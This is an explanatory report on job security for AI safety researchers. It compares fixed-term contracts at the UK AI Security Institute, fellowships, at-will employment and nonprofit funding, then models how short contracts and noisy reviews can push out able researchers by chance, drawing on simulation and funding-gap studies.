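# Fixed-term contracts and job security for AI safety researchers

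## How AI safety researchers are employed

AI safety researchers study the risks of AI systems or try to reduce them. Some look for dangerous abilities in new models before release, some try to work out what goes on inside a model, and others design training methods and monitors to keep models under control. Their main employers are companies that build AI systems, government institutes, universities, and grant-funded nonprofits.

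AI safety research often fails for reasons that have little to do with the researcher. A method that looked promising in January can turn out by December not to work on larger models, or a rival team can publish the same finding a week earlier. How much such a setback harms a researcher's career depends on when the employer next decides whether to keep them, and how much their past work counts in that decision. If those decisions come often, a safety team could lose able people through bad luck alone. The best-known protection against this is academic tenure, an appointment with no end date that a university can end only for stated causes. Whether safety researchers need such protection depends first on what jobs they hold, which vary a great deal between employers.

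### Contracts and horizons

A fixed-term contract ends on a set date unless the employer renews it, so a researcher who joins for two years in March 2026 will by default leave in March 2028. An open-ended contract has no end date, but either side can end it on the terms set by the law and the contract. An engineer in London, for example, may have an open-ended contract that requires the employer to give three months' notice. At-will employment, the usual rule in the United States, is the least protected kind of open-ended job because the employer may dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A company in San Francisco can dismiss a researcher because it has lost interest in a project, without having to show that the researcher's work was bad.

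The renewal horizon is the time until the next decision that can end a person's job. A researcher eight months into a two-year contract has a renewal horizon of at most sixteen months, and less if the employer decides early. The appraisal window is the period of past work that counts in that decision. If a manager looks only at the last six months, a researcher whose best result came nine months ago gets no credit for it.

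Job security in very different jobs can be compared by how long a researcher could count on staying if the employer decided today that it would rather not keep them. This is the researcher's secure horizon. It is the shortest of the time left to the contract's end date, the notice period (where the employer can dismiss without cause) and the time until the money runs out. If only the end date limits it, the secure horizon on a two-year contract falls from 24 months on the first day to two months near the end. Many fixed-term contracts also let the employer give notice early, which makes the end date only an upper limit.

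### Government institutes

The best-documented case of safety researchers on fixed-term contracts is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a research scientist for 12 to 24 months, at £85,000 to £135,000 a year. Existing civil servants could join only on loan from another department, and staff of certain other public bodies only on secondment, which means working at one organisation while keeping a contract with another. Everyone else would be a temporary appointee. Although the term was the same for everyone, temporary appointees took on more risk than civil servants. A civil servant on loan can return to their home department at a grade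 the two departments agree in advance, while a temporary appointee who left a university or company for the post has no job to return to.

The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), confirmed the practice that same month. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request mentions "significant numbers of secondees and fixed term technical hires" and adds that AISI had made some short-term appointments of people whose skills the Civil Service lacked.

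The two-year figure comes from recruitment rules, not from how long AI research takes. British civil servants normally have to win their posts in a fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, can allow exceptions. According to its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), a department that makes an exception on its own authority can appoint someone for at most two years in most circumstances. For senior or highly paid posts, it needs the Commission's approval beforehand and again for any extension. Of the 98,328 people who joined the Civil Service in 2023/24, 6,977 (about 7 percent) were appointed by exception.

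AISI wanted the exceptions so that it could hire quickly. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), it was competing for people who are used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission responded with a "class approval", which lets AISI make a number of such appointments within agreed limits without seeking approval for each person. It raised the number after a pilot. In effect, AISI accepts end dates on these appointments in exchange for hiring quickly.

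The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen AISI appointments for 2025, including the Head of Alignment, the Head of Testing, a senior research scientist and several research and software engineers. All fifteen are temporary appointments with approval for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is typically the grade of a director in a ministry, and the list includes people who match it in either grade or salary, so these are some of the institute's best-paid staff. Fixed terms at AISI therefore extend to senior research staff, whereas in universities they mostly apply to junior researchers. The list doesn't show how common such contracts are across the institute, because it contains only exceptions and leaves out anyone who won a permanent post in open competition.

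The institute's adverts since it was renamed the AI Security Institute are harder to interpret. Applicants for its *Cyber Security researcher* post had to be able to stay for at least 24 months, compared with 12 for the 2024 research scientist post. In December 2025 a job board marked the institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* post as permanent, but the institute's own wording does not mention contract type, and the label may be the job board's guess. An open competition in April 2026 for the *Research Scientist, AISI* post offered the same £85,000 to £135,000 as in 2024 but gave no contract length. The institute also gave none for its *Misuse Red Team* posts that autumn. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, notes that benefits may differ for people on secondments and consulting contracts, but does not state how long anyone else can expect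 to stay.

Perhaps these newer jobs are open-ended, since in the same year the institute stated the term in its adverts for fixed-term jobs. The AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant* advert offered six months at an annual rate of £65,000 to £75,000, and the AI Security Institute's *Delivery Manager* advert offered 24 months running planning for a unit on AI and work. But the inference is weak, because some of the people on 24-month class approvals may have answered adverts that also gave no term. The official documents establish a two-year limit for at least fifteen senior or highly paid staff in 2025. They don't show what share of the institute that limit covers now.

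Temporary appointees can sometimes stay on after their term ends, as the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* includes a category for making suitable ones permanent. However, the Commission generally prefers departments to fill such posts through full competition as soon as they can, so a temporary appointee may have to compete for the job they already do.

A government researcher can also lose a job over security clearance rather than results. Employment in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post depends on obtaining and keeping a high level of clearance. The institute seems to worry about losing staff over pay, too. When it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* in July 2026, it called pay, reward and retention top priorities for its director and chief technical officer, but did not mention contract length.

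### Universities, research institutes and nonprofits

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, hires on both fixed-term and permanent contracts. Its defence and security programme does work on AI security that borders on safety research. In April 2026 the programme advertised a permanent post, *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), at £45,505 to £51,241. In June it advertised a two-year post studying how AI changes cyber-attacks, at £45,505 to £51,465. In August it advertised a 12-month post building AI agents to protect old industrial control systems. The 12-month post had the same pay range as the permanent one, with no extra pay to compensate for the lower job security.

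A new researcher on a twelve-month contract gets perhaps half a year of undistracted work. They spend the first weeks learning the systems, and a sensible person starts applying for other jobs three or four months before the contract ends. If the employer decides on renewal in month nine, work that succeeds in month ten won't count towards the decision.

University researchers who are not yet professors mostly work on similar terms. A postdoctoral researcher, someone with a doctorate who works for a few years in a senior academic's group, usually has a contract of one to three years, matched to the grant that funds it. Renewal depends on whether the head of the group wins more money, which depends only partly on the postdoc's own work. Doctoral students have funding for a set number of years. Professors with tenure, by contrast, have permanent jobs.

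A nonprofit's employment contract can be a poor guide to how long a job will last. The job may well be open-ended on paper, but an organisation that depends on grants can promise salaries only for as long as the grants last. For example, a group of ten people might have money for fourteen months and contracts with one month's notice. Its staff have only one month's security, but the date they all watch is fourteen months away, when a funder decides whether to give again. The funder judges the organisation as a whole, so a researcher who has had an excellent year can lose the job because a colleague's larger project failed. A group with several projects can also keep someone on through a bad year, if the funder lets the group decide how to divide the money.

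### Company fellowships

Fellowships and residencies at AI companies have some of the shortest terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays fellows for four months to carry out an empirical project guided by its researchers and produce a public output, usually a paper. It runs several cohorts a year, including one starting in May 2026, one in July 2026 and one expected to start in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*. The weekly stipend in the 2026 cohorts was $3,850, or £2,310 for fellows in Britain. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the four-month total at a little more than $65,000. The British rate comes to about £39,000 over the same period, not far short of a full year's pay at the bottom of the Turing Institute's scale. Unlike the Turing's 12-month post, the fellowship therefore offers high pay to make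 up for its short term.

A fellowship also works as a long job interview. More than 40 percent of the first cohort went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic, and the company has helped many others find safety jobs elsewhere. Fellows who hope to stay are judged on one project over four months, so a single unlucky choice of experiment can badly hurt their chances. However, over 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced a paper, which suggests that mentors steer them towards projects they can finish in time. A fellow who gets no offer has not lost a job they could have expected to keep, so any harm from chance is mainly in its effect on who enters the field.

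### AI companies

Full-time safety researchers at American AI companies are probably employed at will, with no fixed end date. AI developers do not generally publish their employment contracts, so this is an inference from general practice. Jobs at American technology companies are normally open-ended and at will, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where at-will employment is the legal default. Individual contracts may promise more, such as severance pay. Staff in London offices have somewhat more job security, because British law gives employees a minimum notice period and, after a qualifying time, protection against unfair dismissal.

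AISI's temporary appointees, fellows and most postdocs work from one short contract to the next. Regular company staff have no renewal date, but they can have less job security than someone on a fixed term. Suppose two researchers start on the same day, one on a two-year contract without an early-notice clause and the other employed at will, and both spend their first year on an approach that fails. In month thirteen, the first still has eleven months to produce something better, because the employer cannot act on the failure before the contract ends. The second has no guaranteed time and could be dismissed that day.

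Researchers employed at will may well stay longer than those on fixed-term contracts, but their risk of losing the job is distributed differently. In a hypothetical example, an at-will employer dismisses 10 percent of its researchers each year, spread evenly, while a fixed-term employer keeps everyone for two years and then renews 60 percent. After 23 months, about 82 percent of the at-will researchers and all of the fixed-term researchers still have their jobs. Two months later, the figures are about 80 percent and 60 percent. The fixed-term researchers face all of their risk at the renewal date, while the at-will researchers face a small risk every working day. Which is worse for someone who wants to attempt a slow project depends on how patient the at-will employer is, which can't be learned from the contract.

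Startups pay staff partly in shares, which employees come to own in stages on set dates, a process called vesting. For decades the usual schedule has had a one-year "cliff", meaning that nothing vests until the end of the first year, when the first 25 percent does, as Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes. A researcher granted $400,000 in shares would leave with none of them after eleven months, but with $100,000 worth if the job lasted another month.

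OpenAI cut the time new employees wait for their first equity to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff that December that it would end the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change between those dates, according to the same article. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), quoting the Wall Street Journal, says the purpose was to let new employees take risks "without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived. This is relevant to the question of short horizons because OpenAI's regular staff probably have no end dates in their contracts, yet the company concluded that the vesting date was making some of them cautious. Its explanation makes sense only if new employees can lose their jobs within months.

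Carta gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI faces immense competition for research talent and did not want to miss anyone good. Both motives could have played a part. The change covered new employees in general, with no special provision for safety staff, and did not alter OpenAI's power to dismiss them. It reduced the loss a researcher suffers when dismissed early. Later vesting dates still encourage people to stay, since someone thinking of resigning in May may wait for the shares that vest in June.

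For at-will employees, a performance review works somewhat like a contract renewal date. Large technology companies commonly hold reviews once or twice a year, each covering the six or twelve months since the last. Reviews formally decide pay and promotion, but a poor rating can also be the first step towards dismissal. A safety researcher whose project needs eighteen months will go through at least one review with little to show, and the outcome then depends largely on whether the manager can recognise sound work that has not yet produced results.

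Reorganisations can happen at any time. When a company merges or closes a safety team, ten people can lose their posts at once, regardless of their performance. Governments reorganise too. The official listing now places the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own careers page still places it in DSIT. A change of parent ministry does not by itself end anyone's contract, but it can change who argues for the next budget.

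The table gives the secure horizon at the start of each job. The entries for fixed-term posts apply only if the employer has no right to give notice early.

| Employer | Contract type | Secure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AI company, staff in the US | Open-ended, normally at will | None guaranteed; in practice often the next review or reorganisation |
| AI company, staff in the UK | Open-ended, with notice | The notice period, plus legal protection after a qualifying time |
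| Anthropic fellowship | Fixed term | Four months |
| UK AISI, temporary appointees | Fixed term | 12 to 24 months in the 2024 advert; 24 months for the fifteen senior or highly paid appointees of 2025 |
| UK AISI, civil servants on loan | Loan | 12 to 24 months in the 2024 advert, then a return to the home department |
| UK AISI, research assistant | Fixed term | Six months |
| UK AISI, research scientist posts of 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
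| Alan Turing Institute | Fixed term or permanent | 12 months or two years; for permanent staff, the notice period plus legal protection |
| University, postdoctoral researcher | Fixed term, tied to a grant | Usually one to three years |
| University, tenured professor | No end date; dismissal only for stated causes | Normally the rest of the career |
| Nonprofit living on grants | Often open-ended | The notice period or the remaining funding, whichever is shorter |

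## How short contracts can remove good researchers by chance

When a two-year contract at the AI Security Institute or a four-month fellowship at Anthropic ends, the employer decides whether to keep the researcher based on a limited amount of work. If luck has a large effect on that work, the employer will turn away some people who are above its standard. A simple model can roughly estimate how many, and how that number changes with the length of the contract.

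### A model of renewal

Suppose a researcher's output each year is their ability, which stays constant, plus noise from chance. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, and one year's noise doesn't affect the next year's. When a contract ends, the employer averages the researcher's output since the last review and renews the contract if the average is above a fixed bar.

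The model's unit is one standard deviation of yearly noise, which is the typical size of a year's good or bad luck. A researcher on a one-year contract whose ability is one unit above the bar fails a review only if the year's luck is worse than minus one unit, which happens 15.9 percent of the time. The chance of renewal is therefore 84.1 percent. To last six years, counting the review at the end of the sixth, the researcher has to pass six reviews in a row. The chance of that is 0.841 to the power of six, or about 35 percent, so the employer has a 65 percent chance of losing a researcher whose ability was above the bar the whole time.

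Longer contracts help because good and bad years partly cancel out. The noise in an average of n years has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the same researcher is √n standard deviations above the bar when the employer looks at n years together. There are also fewer reviews to fail. The chance of passing every review in six years is Φ(√n)^(6/n), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

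| Contract length | Typical luck in the average | Chance of renewal at each review | Reviews in six years | Chance of losing the good researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.00 | 84.1% | 6 | 65% |
| Two years | 0.71 | 92.1% | 3 | 22% |
| Three years | 0.58 | 95.8% | 2 | 8% |
| Six years | 0.41 | 99.3% | 1 | 0.7% |

Lengthening contracts from one year to two brings the largest gain, removing two thirds of the losses. On the same assumptions, a good researcher fails a single four-month trial 28 percent of the time. If an employer using one-year contracts decides on renewal in month nine and ignores the last three months, the chance of losing a good researcher over six years rises from 65 to 72 percent.

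The risk of losing the job depends heavily on how far above the bar the researcher is. Someone two units above it has a 13 percent risk within six years on one-year contracts, and less than 1 percent on two-year contracts. Someone exactly at the bar has an even chance of passing each review and almost never lasts six years on one-year contracts. So competent researchers near the bar are most at risk, and outstanding ones are fairly safe unless their results depend unusually heavily on luck.

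### What longer contracts cost

Longer contracts provide this protection, but they also make the employer wait longer to part with people it should not keep. The review at the end of a long contract identifies weak researchers more reliably, but it comes later. A researcher one unit below the bar passes a one-year review 15.9 percent of the time. The average stay for such a researcher is the contract length divided by the chance of failing a review. With one-year contracts, that is 1/0.841, or 1.2 years. It rises to 2.2 years with two-year contracts, 3.1 with three-year contracts and 6.0 with six-year contracts.

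The best contract length depends on what share of new hires are good. Suppose half are one unit above the bar and half are one unit below, so that a year of a good researcher gains the employer as much as a year of a weak one loses. Over six years, moving from one-year to two-year contracts keeps the average good researcher for 1.5 more years and the average weak one for 1.0 more, a net gain. Moving from two years to three adds only 0.3 years of the good researcher and another 1.0 of the weak one, a net loss. If four in five hires are good, three-year contracts beat two-year ones, although six-year contracts still lose more than they gain. An employer that screens strictly before hiring therefore has more reason to offer long contracts than one that hires people on trial. This calculation leaves out the cost of finding replacements, which would favour longer contracts, and the harm to the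 person dismissed.

The two kinds of mistake also last for different lengths of time. *The Logic of the Tenure Decision* recommends that a department vote no whenever it has doubts about a candidate, because tenure guarantees employment and the candidate should bear the burden of proof. That reasoning is much weaker for a two-year renewal. An employer that wrongly renews a contract can correct the mistake two years later, but a good researcher who has left may not come back.

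A single unreliable selection does the employer little damage. *Career policy and research output* (van Bochove, 2012), a working paper from Leiden University, also treats output as a mixture of talent and luck, with skill growing over time. When luck and talent vary equally and a university keeps the better-performing half of its researchers after one period, their average talent is 89 percent of what a perfect choice would give, compared with 67 percent for a random choice. After three periods of observation, the figure is 96 percent. The average falls so little because most of the people wrongly rejected are only slightly better than those wrongly kept. The heavy losses in the renewal model come from repeating an unreliable selection every year and discarding the earlier evidence each time.

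### Contract length and the record that counts

An employer can use that evidence by averaging the researcher's whole record at each annual review. The good researcher then keeps the job if that average is above the bar at all six reviews. The chance of falling below it is 15.9 percent at the first review, as before. It is only 2.7 percent at the second, because most people who passed the first have a surplus that can offset a weak second year, then 0.8 percent at the third and about 0.5 percent for the last three together. The total is 20 percent, compared with 65 percent when each review covers only the latest year.

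The weak researcher gains almost nothing from the change and still leaves after 1.2 years on average. With yearly reviews of the whole record, the employer therefore loses slightly fewer good researchers than with two-year contracts and parts with weak ones a year sooner. In this model, how much of the record the employer considers matters more than how often it decides.

Four fifths of the remaining losses happen at the first review, when the record covers only one year. An employer could avoid most of these by delaying that review. If the first review comes after three years and is followed by yearly reviews of the whole record, the chance of losing the good researcher within six years is about 5 percent, and the weak one stays 3.1 years. Under ordinary three-year contracts, the weak researcher stays just as long, but the chance of losing the good one is 8 percent.

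Some direct evidence suggests that luck begins to average out at about three years. Abramo, D'Angelo and Cicero (2012), in *What is the appropriate length of the publication period*, ranked 30,611 Italian university scientists by citations to their papers, using between one and six years of work. The rankings were strongly random for periods under three years. Among 26 aerospace researchers, 19 had no cited output for 2007 and 2008. Eleven of the 19 also had none over the full six years, but the other eight had some. Of those eight, three ranked in the second-best quarter of the field's active researchers over the six years, three in the quarter below and two in the bottom quarter. A university judging by the two-year record could not have told the eight from the eleven. The method somewhat exaggerates the randomness of the shortest periods, because the citation count stopped in June 2009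 and papers from 2008 had little time to collect any. The sample also included only scientists who had kept a post throughout.

Employers outside universities seem to learn at a similar speed. *The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange, 2007) reports that employers' initial errors about a worker's productivity fall by half within three years.

However, a whole-record review is ideal only if ability stays fixed. Kahn and Lange (2010), in *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, followed the pay and performance ratings of 9,391 managers at one American firm over twenty years. If ability were fixed, the firm would have less left to learn about each manager as the years passed. But pay kept responding to new ratings even among managers with long experience, which is consistent with ability that keeps changing. If a safety researcher's skills also change, say because the methods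 they know stop working on newer models, results from five years ago are weak evidence of how they will perform next year. The sensible review period is then longer than a year but shorter than a career, with older work counting for less.

### How much of research output is luck

The renewal model assumes that the good researcher is one unit of yearly luck above the bar. How realistic this is depends on how noisy research is. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) estimated this noise for 28 creative fields, using data that included the careers of 1.2 million scientists. It measured a paper's impact by its citations over ten years and treated impact as the product of a personal factor, constant for each scientist, and a luck factor drawn afresh for each paper. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of ability and noise, the same structure as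 in the renewal model. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in every field. Its share was 0.517 in theoretical computer science, probably the closest of these fields to AI safety, and 0.555 in astronomy.

A share of 0.517 means that luck in a single paper varies slightly more than ability does between people. Suppose the bar for renewal is set at average ability, and a researcher is one standard deviation above it, which makes them better than about five in six of their colleagues. If they produce one result a year, they have a 67 percent chance of losing the job within six one-year contracts. With four independent results a year, the noise in the yearly average halves and the chance falls to 15 percent. A safety researcher who spends a year on one large experiment is therefore far more exposed to chance than an equally able colleague who runs four small ones, and short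 contracts would give researchers a reason to switch to small experiments.

Janosov and colleagues' measure of luck is broad, though. It includes all variation between one scientist's papers, even when the scientist deliberately chose to write a modest one. It also relies on ten years of citations, which no employer has when a contract is about to end.

Employers often do have a list of accepted papers, but acceptance depends partly on luck too. Safety researchers often publish at the large AI conferences, which choose each paper on the advice of a few reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent 166 papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 882 in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of the papers in 2014 and 23.0 percent in 2021. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

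In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) simulated reviewing at ICLR, another leading conference, with reviewers who disagree as much as the real ones did in their first round of ratings. In the simulation, a paper that would rank in the top tenth over many independent reviews had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023, and one in four for the 2027 conference. Fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale caused most of the latest year's increase. Huang found no robust trend in the instability of ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2025, but used final scores, which come after reviewers have seen each other's opinions. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores over nearly the same years, so the two results are compatible.

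A researcher whose paper is rejected two months before their contract ends has to explain the rejection to the people deciding on renewal, whereas with two years left they could revise the paper and submit it again. Employers can avoid much of the noise in peer review by reading the paper themselves, which managers in safety teams can usually do.

But managers' judgements are noisy too. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at 0.65 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found a correlation of 0.61 for ratings collected for research, but only 0.45 for ratings that employers collected for administrative purposes, the kind that could decide a renewal. At 0.45, more than half of the variation in ratings depends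 on who gave them. Not all of that is error, because two managers may see different parts of someone's work.

Longer contracts do little to reduce this source of noise. A manager who underrates a researcher in the first year will probably still do so in the third, so the mistake doesn't average out the way bad luck in experiments does. Adding a second reviewer helps more, because averaging two such ratings would raise the reliability from 0.45 to about 0.62, by the standard formula for combining independent judgements.

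### When a whole team has a bad year

Researchers on the same safety team share much of their luck, which this section has so far treated as independent. A company may withdraw the model the team was studying, or a new training method may make the team's findings from the past year irrelevant.

Suppose all ten members of a team are one unit above the bar, and a setback lowers everyone's output by two units for a year. On one-year contracts, each then has a 16 percent chance of renewal, so the employer can expect to lose 8.4 of the ten. On two-year contracts, the bad year lowers each person's two-year average by one unit, exactly to the bar, so about five leave. The expected loss is 2.8 people with three-year contracts and 0.5 with six-year contracts. Staggered end dates would spread the exits over several years without reducing them.

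Shared luck makes exits cluster, even when it leaves each person's risk the same. Suppose that all ten researchers are on one-year contracts, and that half the variance in yearly luck is common to the team and half is individual. Each researcher still has a 15.9 percent chance of failing a review, so the team still loses an average of 1.6 people a year, the same as when everyone's luck is separate.

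| In one year, for a team of ten | Separate luck | Half the luck shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who leave | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance that nobody leaves | 18% | 46% |
| Chance that at least five leave | 1.3% | 11% |

A team that loses one or two people each year can pass on what it knows to their replacements. If it loses half its members at once, few of those left can train the newcomers or remember why an earlier experiment failed. Such a loss would happen about once in eighty years if each member's luck were separate, and about once in nine years if the members shared their luck.

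A fair employer would allow for a setback that hit everyone. If it could remove the shared half of the noise completely, each good researcher's chance of failing a one-year review would drop from 16 to 8 percent. Economists disagree about whether employers do this, at least for chief executives, the group they have studied most. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after a bad period for the whole industry, which no single executive controls. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of dismissal. *Luck and CEO Turnover*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, rejects the idea that boards widely blame executives for bad luck, and finds that boards judging firms against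 their industry explains the record reasonably well. A research manager is closer to the work than a company board and should find it easier to tell a shared setback from individual failure. But the manager may not have the final say if the people above them see only a team that produced nothing for a year.

### Petersen and colleagues' simulation

The renewal model assumes that each review is independent of earlier ones. In real careers, a bad year makes the next one harder, because people with good recent results get the better projects, collaborators and grants. Petersen, Riccaboni, Stanley and colleagues simulated careers with this feedback in *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) and concluded that short contracts can end careers through chance alone.

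Petersen and colleagues began with the publication records of 300 physicists: the 100 most cited in their field, another 100 who were also highly cited, and 100 assistant professors at the top fifty American physics departments. Output tended to accelerate over a career. The total number of papers after t years grew roughly as t to the power of 1.4 in the two senior groups and 1.3 among the assistant professors, so in twice the time a physicist produced about two and a half times as many papers. The team took this acceleration as a sign that early success helps bring later success. The number of papers also varied a great deal from year to year, and even highly successful physicists regularly had poor years. Falls were about as common as rises of the same size.

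The simulation has 1,000 agents, who stand for researchers, and runs for 100 periods. Each period is about the time it takes to produce a publication. In every period the program hands out 1,000 opportunities one at a time, and an agent's chance of getting each one depends on their past record. The record of agent i at time t is a weighted sum of past output:

w_i(t) = n_i(t−1) × e^(−c) + n_i(t−2) × e^(−2c) + n_i(t−3) × e^(−3c) + …

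Here n_i(t−1) is the number of opportunities the agent captured one period ago, and c sets how quickly old work loses weight. With c = 0, a result from fifty periods ago counts as much as one from the last period. With c = 0.1, work loses about 10 percent of its weight each period. With c = 1, each period counts for 37 percent as much as the one after it, so the latest period carries most of the weight.

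The chance that agent i captures the next opportunity is its record, w_i(t), raised to the power π, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all agents. The exponent π (a parameter here, not 3.14) sets how strongly a good record attracts new work. With π = 0, every agent has the same chance regardless of record. With π = 1, an agent with twice another's record has twice the chance, and with π = 1.2 it has 2.3 times the chance.

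All agents start with the same record and the same potential, but about 37 percent of agents get nothing from the first round of 1,000 opportunities, purely by chance. Their later chances depend on c, as the formulas show for π = 1. With c = 0, an agent has half the average chance of capturing the next opportunity after one empty period, and a sixth of the average after five in a row. With c = 1, where the system is forgetful, the agent's chance is 27 percent of the average after one empty period and only 0.4 percent of the average after five.

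The table gives the results for π = 1. Each entry is the career length, as a share of the maximum, by which the stated proportion of agents had captured their last opportunity.

| Setting | 10% of careers over by | 25% over by | 50% over by | 75% over by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, full memory | 94% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| c = 0.1 | 20% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| c = 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| c = 10, almost no memory | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

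With full memory, 10 percent of careers end before 94 percent of the maximum length, and many of those probably belong to agents who happened to get nothing in the last few periods. With c = 1, 10 percent end before 1 percent of the maximum length and half end before 5 percent. A few agents survive the early rounds and take most of the opportunities from then on, although they started out no better than anyone else. Stronger competition has a similar effect. With c = 0.1, the simulation produces a wide mix of careers at π = 1, but a small group quickly dominates at π = 1.2.

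### How well the simulation fits a safety team

The simulation assumes that all agents are equal, so every early exit in it is bad luck. It shows that chance can produce stars and failures among identical people, but not what share of real exits happen that way. Real researchers differ in ability, and *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) offers some evidence that the differences last. It tracked 320,564 scientists with at least 25 years of publishing and found that half of the top tenth stayed there as their careers went on, while jumps from one extreme to the other happened in at most 1 percent of cases. This doesn't refute Petersen and colleagues, since their simulation also produces lasting winners from equal beginnings. The sample also includes only people who stayed in science, so it can't show how many able researchers left after an unlucky start.

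The physicists are also a poor test of the part of the argument about job loss. Of the 300, 200 were highly cited and the other 100 held coveted posts, so none had been forced out at the time. Their records support the claims that output fluctuates and that success builds on itself, but Petersen and colleagues never checked the simulated career lengths against physicists who had lost their jobs. Real setbacks do push people out, as *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found for narrowly failed grant applications in American health research.

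More important for employment policy, the simulation contains no contracts, and no employer dismisses anyone. An agent's career ends when they have captured their last opportunity. Petersen and colleagues treat a high c as a short contract, but c measures how quickly past work stops counting. The two often go together, since an employer offering one-year contracts may well look only at the latest year. But a university could give two-year contracts and judge applicants on everything they have published, which would combine a short contract with a low c. In the renewal model, yearly reviews lose 65 percent of good researchers when they cover one year and 20 percent when they cover the whole record.

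Competition in the simulation is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. The number of opportunities is fixed, nobody new arrives, and an agent who is doing badly can't move elsewhere. This fits a safety team whose members compete for a set amount of computing time, or one where six people on temporary contracts compete for two permanent posts. It fits less well when a colleague's success brings the team more money, or when someone who loses a post at one institution finds safety work at another, since the field then keeps that researcher.

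The assumption that recent success brings new opportunities is more realistic for safety work. A researcher with a strong result is likely to get more computing time and the next promising project, while one whose experiment failed may get neither. The assumption of short memory fits some employers better than others. A temporary appointee at the AI Security Institute who competes for a permanent post can present work from a whole career, not just from the contract, which is limited to two years. A company that reviews staff every six months on the last six months' work is much closer to c = 1, even if nobody there has a fixed-term contract. A manager who remembers what a researcher did two years ago, and has the authority to act on it, can offset much of the effect of such short reviews.

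## What happened to researchers when funding or contracts ran out

All the agents in Petersen and colleagues' simulation are equal, so their careers end by chance. In real careers it is hard to tell bad luck from weak work, because funders and employers usually drop the people they think less of. The best evidence comes from cases where funding was delayed or narrowly missed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the staff who depended on it.

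### Late grants in American laboratories

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, supports many university laboratories through R01 grants. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory has to apply for renewal. Only about 20 percent of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Even when an application succeeds, the new money may come late, for instance because Congress has not yet passed a budget.

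*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used these delays to study what happens to laboratory staff. It covers only grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018, and compares laboratories that waited more than 30 days for the new money with laboratories that had no such gap. About a fifth of the grants had a gap, usually of about three months. University payment records showed who had worked in each laboratory in the year before the old grant expired, and tax records showed where those people worked afterwards and what they earned. The sample covered about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one.

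The table gives the effect of a gap on the chance of not working in the United States, averaged over the five years after the old grant expired. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Change in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One grant, all staff | +3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| One grant, postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 | 1.5 to 10.7 |
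| One grant, other non-faculty staff | +2.6 | −0.2 to 5.5 |
| One grant, faculty | +0.3 | −2.7 to 3.3 |
| Several grants, all staff | −0.9 | −2.6 to 0.8 |

Some people would have left even without a funding gap. In single-grant laboratories without a gap, the share of people not working in the US rose from 4.2 percent in the year before the grant expired to 12.3 percent five years after. A gap added 3 percentage points to that rise of about 8, making it almost 40 percent larger. For postdocs and graduate students, a gap made the rise 60 percent larger.

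About half of the extra leavers were missing from the 2020 US census, so they had probably emigrated. People who had also stopped publishing or published less accounted for 87 percent of the effect, so most had not simply taken their research elsewhere. Staff who kept working in the US earned about 20 percent less than their peers in laboratories without a gap. They were more likely to move to another university job, but no more likely to find a new job in industry.

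For a postdoc or a technician, a delay like this is close to pure bad luck. The NIH had approved the project in every laboratory in the sample, so nobody lost a job because reviewers rejected the work in the end. The staff had no control over when Congress passed a budget. If anything, single-grant laboratories with a gap had published more beforehand than those without one, at 12.4 papers a year compared with 9.1. Employment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the grants expired.

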